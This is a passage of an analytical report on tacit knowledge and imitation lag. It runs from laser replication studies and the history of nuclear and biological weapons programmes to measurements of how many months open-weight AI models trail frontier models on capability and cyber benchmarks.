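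Collective tacit knowledge depends on belonging to a community. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* gives the example of a patient with a rash. A doctor can diagnose it by following written steps, but these presuppose that the patient found the rash troublesome enough to seek help, and that judgment varies between cultures. Collins sees no foreseeable way to put this kind of knowledge fully into words. Lacking it should hold back outsiders, who would have to join the community to acquire it, but it should make little difference between people trained in the same field. In the sapphire case, Collins found no sign that the two groups had to pass on anything so basic, because they already shared a scientific language.

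It is hard to tell from a case study which kind of tacit knowledge delayed a follower, because all three usually occur together and people acquire all of them through contact with someone who has them. Collins now thinks that much of what the TEA laser builders lacked was relational, but *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, which he wrote with Evans, describes the knowledge needed to build and handle experimental equipment as somatic, or bodily. Better papers and more openness could have saved the builders much of the trouble if they mainly lacked relational knowledge, but they would have needed the practice anyway if they mainly lacked bodily skill.

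A medical study gives some support to the relational reading. Henry and his colleagues filmed consultations, then asked doctors and patients to comment on the recordings. Most of the comments were about things people had not noticed at the time but could put into words once they saw them.

### Objections

Thornton doubts that keeping the wire in the TEA laser short counts as knowledge. Nobody knew that its length mattered, and the builders got it right only because they copied a design in which it happened to be short. Collins had already answered a similar objection from a reviewer by saying that to know something is to be able to do it. On his view, a person who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride, even if they don't know how they do it.

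That answer fits bicycles better than it fits the wire, because a cyclist responds to every wobble, while the laser builders were not responding to the wire's length. The short wire may be better described as a feature of the apparatus, which anyone who copied the apparatus closely enough would reproduce without needing to know that it mattered. If so, a follower who can examine or buy the finished product may need less help from people than Collins's account suggests. But the group whose apparently exact copy never fired shows how hard it can be to know what counts as close enough.

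Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, disputes the third kind. He argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting with one another, which doesn't require the group as a whole to hold any knowledge. If Turner is right, a person who has learned enough this way might be able to take all of the knowledge to a new employer, whereas Collins's view implies that some of it would be of little use away from the community.

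*Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) criticises the definition and name of relational tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks this kind deserves more attention than Collins gives it, because the line between tacit and explicit is blurred and people can exploit this in disputes. For instance, a leading lab might say that its methods are impossible to explain when it would rather not explain them. The scientists who told the truth but not the whole truth show that a visitor would struggle to tell the difference.

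Pinch (2013) questions some of Collins's examples and sees a tension between his account of tacit knowledge and his idea of the experimenters' regress. According to the regress, scientists who disagree about what an experiment should find cannot settle the matter by repeating it, because they also disagree about which attempts were competent. But Collins treats tacit knowledge as something real that a scientist either has or lacks, which seems to require a way of telling who is competent. The laser and sapphire cases largely avoid this problem, because a laser either fires or doesn't, and errors in measuring sapphire's Q nearly always make the result too low.

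### What two small cases can show

Both studies cover only a few physicists doing hands-on work. Collins called the TEA laser probably "untypically suitable" for making his point, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. The cases show that papers can leave out what a competent reader needs to reproduce an experiment, but not how often this happens. Other researchers have since applied the same idea to nuclear weapons, where the stakes and the secrecy were far greater.

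The finding that nobody built the laser from papers alone is also weaker than it sounds, because a scientist who got stuck could telephone someone or arrange a visit, so few had reason to spend years struggling with the literature. Collins accepts that a laboratory might have reinvented the device without reading about it. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building a more advanced version, although the simpler design had not occurred to them. In July 1999, only weeks after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group reported that it had independently matched the Russian sapphire results using tungsten wire.

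The West took 20 years to match the Moscow measurements, but that figure is a poor guide to how long the skill takes to learn. The count starts at the original measurements, and Western groups were trying for only some of that time. Collins attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, but the Cold War had also kept the two sides apart and made it harder for Western scientists to judge Russian work. Once the Glasgow group had visited Moscow, they needed about a year to match the measurements, including roughly three weeks of working side by side.

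Doubt about the results may have delayed researchers nearly as much as lack of skill did. A physicist told Collins that even the common helium-neon laser takes so much patience to start that you would never believe it could work if you didn't already know that it did. Roger Bannister's rivals could be sure that he had run the mile in under four minutes, but Braginsky's rivals had only a published number. Until they trusted it, they had little reason to keep adjusting the thread.

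## What secrecy and copying did in weapons programmes

Governments that wanted nuclear weapons had far more money and much stronger reasons to keep going than laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, which could give up if they failed. Some governments also had stolen plans. If motive, money and information are enough for fast copying, we should see it in these programmes.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh examined the record in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argue that the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb assumes the physics in textbooks is enough to build one. If designers also need skills they learn from one another, those skills could die out when nobody practises them. After perhaps two generations, a country that still had the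 drawings would have to reinvent the weapon.

Their definition of tacit knowledge, which *Learning to Build the Bomb* in Physics Today quotes, does not distinguish between Collins's three kinds. Their evidence therefore helps show whether documents are enough, but is less useful for identifying which kind of tacit knowledge was missing.

### Why the designers needed more than physics

MacKenzie and Spinardi start with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Physicists had the basic idea by early 1943, and some expected the rest to be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the only hard part would be producing the nuclear material. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first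 plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

Part of that growth came from a decision to do some material processing on site, but much of it came from engineering problems that the physicists had assumed would be easy. The physicists may have lacked only explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the history suggests otherwise, but admit that historians had not set out to answer that question.

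They then interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, discussing only unclassified matters. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said even the best ones left out important physics, so someone had to judge which results to trust. A new designer with a suitable background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Estimates of the number of fully experienced designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from 50 to 70. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues, and no design went into production without extensive review.

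Many of the interviewees had a reason to stress judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the argument that designers can only learn by testing would help their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the programs, didn't claim that the programs were enough either. A harder objection is that most of the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, so their experience may not apply to simpler ones.

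### How long the followers took

The third kind of evidence is the spread of the bomb from one country to another. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for the five best-documented programmes.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
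| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

Every follower in the weapons programmes took longer than the leader. The Soviet Union took about a third longer and China about three times as long, whereas Mansfield's industrial imitators took about 70% as long as the innovator.

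The Soviet programme had the best stolen information. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of an American bomb in 1945. Soviet designers had begun their own design but decided it was safer to copy one known to work. None of them had worked on the American project. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

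The information did let the Soviets pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. Some of that help came from the American government's official history, published in 1945, which disclosed the broad approaches that had succeeded. Espionage therefore seems to have reduced the number of unsuccessful approaches the Soviets tried much more than it reduced the work of making a chosen approach succeed.

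Britain had information and also more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but they compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the American laboratory's work. But none of them had seen every part of that work, and they could know what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. The team also had to change the design it had meant to copy. The first plans for a British atomic research establishment provided for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

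This comparison fits poorly with the know-how view, because Britain had experienced people and still took longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. Stalin gave the Soviet project top priority. Britain had less money for its own project, and other parts of the state were reluctant to release skilled staff. Resources seem to have mattered more than personal contact, at least in these two cases.

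Chinese designers got little help from the Soviet weapons experts sent to advise them, whom they remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The Soviet Union had also promised a prototype but never delivered it. Pakistan reportedly received the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested, but still needed several years to master part of it. An American official remarked that having instructions doesn't guarantee success on the first try.

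Iraq's programme began in the mid-1970s but had not produced a weapon when the country lost the Gulf War in 1991, even though its staff had searched the literature thoroughly and bought advanced equipment from Western companies. MacKenzie writes in *Wasting Assets*, an essay for the London Review of Books, that up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers took part. He blames a shortage of skills, including skill in using the imported machines. But an Israeli air raid in 1981 also left an important reactor useless, and foreign governments stopped some purchases, so missing skills cannot explain the whole delay.

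Documents were not always enough, even within one country. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Few of them had designed a weapon before, and the two laboratories got on badly. Livermore's first three tests failed or disappointed, and it had no success until March 1955, partly because it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

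MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge evidence against their argument. As far as they could tell, the first test in every foreign programme succeeded, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire without teachers. Experience also seems to have made later steps easier. Of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, three did so faster than the Americans had. Knowing that the hydrogen bomb was feasible also helped, since doubts about its feasibility had slowed the Americans.

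The biggest difficulty in interpreting the dates is that each of these countries had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, note that this took a massive effort in a Soviet Union devastated by war. The dates don't show how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available at the start, so they decline to estimate it. Their evidence makes it hard to believe that good drawings are enough, but it can't show how much of a four-year or nine-year delay was due to missing know-how.

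### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, Livermore tried to study the problem of weapon design on its own. France had become the fourth nuclear power, and American analysts wondered how many more there might be. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

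According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the three could use libraries and computers but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from an expert's raised eyebrow that they were on the wrong track. This rule guarded against the kind of learning Collins described, in which laser builders picked up a good deal by watching their hosts.

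The laboratory had planned for the experiment to take one year, but it ended after three, in April 1967, with a hypothetical test. The designers had put in about three person-years of work in total. James Frank, the laboratory scientist who edited the report, described the experiment as a success. According to Dobson, Frank told the designers that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The designers recognised that they had two advantages over the wartime scientists, as they knew a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research.

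The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes a critique by two Livermore reviewers, who found that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the designers' figures and thought the designers' confidence was unwarranted. Historian Alex Wellerstein's *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) drew attention to these doubts after the experiment's report had become famous as proof that no design secrets were left. Censors removed much of the report before its release, so outsiders cannot settle who was right.

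The result shows that a few able people could get surprisingly far on paper. But Frank said that they were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also never had to build anything, and the report assumed that the country would have the factories, laboratories and staff it needed. In a later briefing, Frank said that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer than a stolen set of blueprints.

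The experiment is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's account. By the 1960s, published research had made explicit much of what the first designers had to discover, which reduced the work of producing a design. The three physicists also did not have to get components to work, a task that took Britain and the Soviet Union years.

### How the United States lost its own know-how

The same problem can affect the original developer. Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in some American warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the production facilities except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided it needed more Fogbank.

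GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, says that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank and that nearly all the experienced staff had retired or left. The agency knew this was a serious risk, so it planned to open a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant while waiting, and consider an easier substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency moved money away from the pilot plant. It also put off work on the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and assumed it could do so again.

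In March 2007 the final batches had problems. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: about $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready during the delay.

Following the surviving records was not enough to reproduce Fogbank. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites an article from Los Alamos, according to which staff reconstructed the process from historical documents and got a purer product than the original. The old impurity mattered, so they had to change the process to bring it back. As with the short wire in the TEA laser, people had got something right without realising that it was important.

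NNSA denies the popular story that it lost the recipe for FOGBANK or forgot how to make it, but concedes that retirements complicated the restart. Its answers are reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The Center also objected to press reports that blamed the delays on disappearing expertise. GAO's conclusion is mainly about management, and it notes that the late opening of the plant matches the one-year delay almost exactly.

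Both explanations are probably right. Lost knowledge made the restart risky, and poor management used up the time set aside for relearning. The agency had legal access to everything that remained of the original programme, a great advantage over any foreign copier. It still took about eight years from the decision to restart until the agency was producing the material successfully in 2008.

### When secrecy slows the people it protects

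Biological weapons programmes also achieved less than their budgets suggested. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares several state programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, and one run by a Japanese sect. She finds that money and qualified scientists did not ensure success. Success depended more on whether managers let specialists work together for long periods, kept teams stable and protected them from political interference. This was especially difficult in covert programmes, because strict secrecy kept teams from learning from one another.

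Kathleen Vogel reaches a similar view in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She criticises American intelligence analysts for concentrating on materials and technology and paying too little attention to the social conditions in which people learn to use them.

Much of this evidence comes from former participants, who may prefer to blame their managers. But leaders still have to weigh this drawback of secrecy against its benefit. Rules that stop a colleague from reading another team's results make the results harder for a spy to collect, but may also stop the colleague from noticing a mistake.

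### Why complex weapons became harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons has become harder since the 1940s, when nuclear weapons were first built, despite the internet and global trade. They think the "advantage of backwardness", which many scholars of international relations believe in, was more plausible a century ago. The article describes this advantage as a rising state's ability to close the gap by making free use of the leader's research.

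The Gillis contrast Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, with China, which was struggling to match American stealth fighters when they wrote. Between the two cases, weapons became vastly more complex, which changed how companies develop and produce them. In the Gillis' view, the added difficulty of imitation outweighed the benefits of better communications.

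Gady (2019) summarises the consequence in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, an interview for The Diplomat, as a large reduction in what a country can gain from industrial espionage and reverse engineering. A system with many interdependent parts leaves little room for mistakes. The Gillis point out in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a failure rate of one in a thousand would be unacceptable in the engine of a single-engine fighter. They also attribute part of the difficulty to tacit knowledge. In War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, they quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

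Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2019). The think tank CNAS (2019) was also more worried about China. It argued that the Soviet Union had never matched American military technology, but that China might, because its technological capabilities were growing as fast as its economy.

The difference between the two cases may reflect the followers as well as the weapons, because Imperial Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, while China had started much further behind. A rival can also reduce a leader's advantage without copying its best aircraft, for example by building cheaper weapons that threaten them. And a finding that someone has not caught up "yet" can become outdated, as Wang's judgement about open models and GPT-4 did.

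### What carries over to software

Much of what delayed these programmes has no close equivalent in AI. Bomb makers depended on skilled machinists and on materials that varied from batch to batch. No two weapons built to the same design were exactly alike, and designers had to judge whether the differences mattered, whereas copies of a model's weights are identical. The Soviets still had four years of work to do after they received Fuchs's diagram, but a company that stole a finished model's weights could run the model as soon as it had suitable computers.

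MacKenzie and Spinardi say that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, but that there is no reason in principle why re-creating a skill should be easier than acquiring it the first time. Stolen weights would therefore help much less with building the next model than with running the stolen one.

Nuclear tests were so expensive and politically sensitive that bomb designers had few chances to check their judgement. AI developers can try an idea cheaply on many small models before risking a large one. The final training runs are closer to nuclear tests, since a company can afford only a few and mistakes are expensive.

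The organisational lessons apply more directly to frontier AI. Los Alamos and the British programme both needed far more people than their founders had expected, because the work combined so many specialities. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis writes that a would-be nuclear power needs institutions able to manage large construction projects, as well as money and scientists. A frontier AI developer also has to combine the work of people who prepare data, run huge clusters of chips and build practice environments. Software can also be hard to imitate. The Gillis name aerospace software, which has to work with every other part of the aircraft, as one of the fields in which China lagged.

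AI companies trying to catch up can hire the leader's staff, a large advantage that most later nuclear programmes lacked. The Soviet Union, France and China all built their first bombs without experienced designers from another country's programme, while researchers move between AI companies every month. Nuclear delays caused by a lack of know-how therefore probably overstate how long the same obstacle would hold back an AI company.

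Chips may be the better parallel to nuclear material. Producing the material usually cost far more than designing the weapon, and a country without it could not build a bomb, however much its scientists knew. If AI developers depend on compute in the same way, some of the delays that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe are at least as good evidence that compute limits the spread of AI capabilities as that know-how does.

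## How many months followers are behind

A country becomes a nuclear power on the day of its first successful test, so historians can date leader and followers by the same kind of event. AI has no such event, so researchers compare test scores and calculate the lag as the difference between two dates:

lag at release = follower's release date − first date on which a leader had reached the follower's score

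The index Raschka uses comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, and its weights came out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached that level.

To find the lag on a later day, one replaces the follower's release date with that day. The other date stays fixed until a better follower appears, so the lag grows by one day every day. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93. When a better follower appears, the other date moves forward and the lag drops.

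The lag can drop sharply even if the new model is only slightly better. On 26 January 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's ECI scale was DeepSeek-V3.2, with 146.5 points. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score 285 days earlier. On 27 January Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, a level that closed models had first reached with GPT-5 173 days earlier. A gain of less than two points cut the lag by 112 days because frontier scores had hardly risen between o3 and GPT-5.

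A new model from a leader doesn't change this kind of lag. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score on Raschka's index to 368, which left Kimi 31 points behind, but it didn't change the date when a leader first reached Kimi's score of 337. The lag measures how long a past lead lasted, and on 3 December nobody could know how long Fable 5.2 would stay ahead.

A follower's average lag also depends on which days are counted, because the lag is smallest on the days it releases a model. Suppose a follower is L days behind at each release and releases a new model every D days. Its lag grows from L to L + D between releases and averages L + D/2. For example, a follower that is 64 days behind at each release and releases every 60 days is 94 days behind on average.

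### Why months and points disagree

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% range 1.1 to 5.3). In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. The corresponding gaps on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 7 and 8 points.

The 8-point gap implies a lag nearly three months longer than Epoch AI reports. The top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, a leader needs 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months to gain 8 points.

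Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from different random selections of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it beats that model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous, because an open model can count as having caught up even when it is probably worse. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

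The choice of rule could change Kimi K2.6's lag from 153 days to 130. K2.6 scored 151.0 in April 2026, 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November 2025. The strict rule counts from Gemini 3 Pro because K2.6 scored lower. But the 90% ranges of the two scores overlap, so the generous rule could well treat the models as equals and count from the next better model, GPT-5.2 Pro.

That leaves about a month unexplained. The 14 points a year is a long-run average, but the frontier moves in jumps. Epoch AI also revises old scores as new test results come in, and it raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score from 159.4 in May to 161.7 in September. Applying the strict rule to the September scores gives a lag of nearly seven months for the same period.

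The strict rule is better for measuring how long a lead lasts. Under the generous rule, poor measurements shorten the estimated lag because they make it harder to show that the older model was ahead.

The rise from three months to four is also weaker evidence of a growing lag than it looks. It lies well within the uncertainty of the first estimate, and Epoch AI calculated the two averages differently. The October figure averages the time open models took to reach each ECI score. When open models quickly match a big jump by a leader, they reach many scores at once, which lowers this average. The May figure averages the lag over days, so long waits for the next good open model count for more.

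The lag also varied widely around the October average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, unlike those in a private one, which the organisers keep secret. Developers may train on public questions by accident, because copies are all over the web, or build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Either would inflate a model's score relative to its ability.

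In the spring of 2026, the best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. These figures measure the time between the first closed model and the first open model reaching set score levels on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. The method probably favours closed models a little, because testers tend to run more of them, and testing more models makes it more likely that one reaches a level by luck.

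The difference between public and private scores also shows up within a single model. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) claimed that its open-weight GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, which would have put it at most two months behind when it came out in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, disagreed. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a private benchmark, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than Opus 4.6, a model more than four months older. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public programming benchmark, they scored 75% and 81%.

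Poor hosting can make an open model look worse than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and use another company's copy of the model, which may be set up badly. This would inflate the measured lag most on private benchmarks. Poor hosting probably doesn't explain the PortBench result, though, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce two of Zhipu's published scores.

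The type of task may explain part of the difference. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 84% on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-5's 87%, and slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. On Cybench, a set of multi-step hacking challenges, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 74%. Cybench is public too, so that gap cannot be due to the benchmark being private. If private benchmarks contain more of the tasks that followers do poorly on, they would show a longer lag even if nobody had tuned a model to the public ones.

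Everyday work is harder to measure than either. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, almost matching the 88.8 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models.

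### Hacking and long tasks

Government testers have studied the lag most closely for cyberattacks, because the lag is how long defenders have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

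The two ends of the range come from different tests. One test has 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst could attempt to others that need over ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI also found the two models comparable on its own cyber tests.

In the other test, a model has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

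Lyptus Research, a group of safety researchers, measured models' cyber skill by how long a human would need to do the tasks they can complete. It estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of tasks the best models can complete has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so closed models could do tasks about twice as long as open models could.

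By October Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. It matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests and their estimated ranges overlap, so this doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer. But two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large gains at hacking in April 2026, and AISI had warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar gains.

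Another way to measure the lag is to time how long followers take to gain a particular capability. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.3 was released less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. A lag measured this way is often shorter than one based on scores, because a follower can have the capability without performing as well as the leader.

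Mozilla estimated a more general lag from data collected by METR, an independent evaluator. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. If the leaders' task length doubles every T months, then

lag = T × log₂(leader's task length ÷ follower's task length)

In Mozilla's fit, the length of tasks that closed models could do doubled every 5.5 months, and open models lagged by 4.4 months. Closed models could therefore do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours, so an open model of the same date would manage about seven. Mozilla also found that open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and small errors in either doubling time would change that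 estimate a lot.

### Followers with closed models

All these estimates compare open models with closed ones, but many closed models also come from followers. On Epoch AI's September scores and under the strict rule, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 were both about seven months behind when they came out in July 2026. Kimi K3, launched a week later, was 4.4 months behind. The leading companies follow one another more closely. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed GPT-5.2 Pro by 56 and 70 days.

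These comparisons don't fit well with the simplest version of the compute view, because xAI and Meta are among the biggest buyers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, and Moonshot about 4 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi came out four months later and had almost the same ECI score (146.1 against 146.9), with roughly a hundredth of the training compute. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative. Both figures also exclude the compute each company used for experiments. If Moonshot trained Kimi on a teacher model's answers, its figure also leaves out the compute that the teacher's developer used.

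The estimates also miss models that leaders have not released, which would make the lag behind the best existing model longer.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The strongest claim that the lag is shrinking comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that carry out long tasks with tools. For each era, they chose benchmarks that people cared about at the time and measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

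Three eras is a small sample, and the result depends on which models and benchmarks represent each one. For example, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was only 34 days behind on the ECI, because o1 had been the first closed model to reach R1's score. On Raschka's index it was 130 days behind, counting from the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1. On the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 had not caught up, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an improved version in May.

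They also interpret their scores cautiously. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around its models.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how risky it is to extend a trend. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on about 3 December 2026, but he did not believe the result. He repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. The lag in programming had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. When 3 December came, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from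 the same company.

The table shows the direction on each measure that covers more than one period.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, generous rule (Epoch AI) | 3.5 months, 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 | Steady, within the uncertainty |
| Lag at release (Raschka) | 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (R1) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 175 days (Ergo) | No clear trend |
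| First closed model of each era (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months | 4.8 and 6 months | Shrinking |
| Average of 18 benchmarks (Dborin) | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months | Steady |
| Programming index (Dborin) | 15 months | 1 to 2 months | Shrinking |
| Public and private benchmarks | Shortest around January 2025 | 4 to 6 months public, 8 to 10 private | Growing |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | 6 to 10 months | 4 to 7 months | Shrinking until mid-2026 |

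Some of these disagreements come from the choice of starting date. Anyone who starts from R1's release in January 2025 will probably find a growing lag, because open models were unusually close to the frontier then. It is much easier to find a shrinking lag when starting from 2023, when open models needed over a year to reach GPT-4. On the stricter measures, the lag has probably stayed around four to seven months since 2025, with large swings from one release to the next.

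The gap in points has been less stable. On 1 September 2026 the best open model was five ECI points behind, compared with an average of eight earlier in the year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 then scored 174. That was about six points above the frontier trend since September 2024. If leaders are speeding up, followers can fall further behind in points while staying the same number of months behind.

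The lag also seems to depend on the kind of work. It has shrunk most in programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can build practice tasks cheaply. It is longer for work that takes many steps and for some tests of vision. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. This fits Lambert's expectation that followers will have more trouble with specialised work than with programming.

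## What a model learns from another model's answers

Followers have caught up fastest in programming, where a computer can check the answers. Distillation may be part of the reason, because a follower can collect a leader's answers and train only on the correct ones. How much the student model learns depends partly on whether its developer can get the teacher model's full set of probabilities or only its finished text.

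### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one that needed little enough computing power to serve many users. They trained the small model on the probabilities that the large one gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones.

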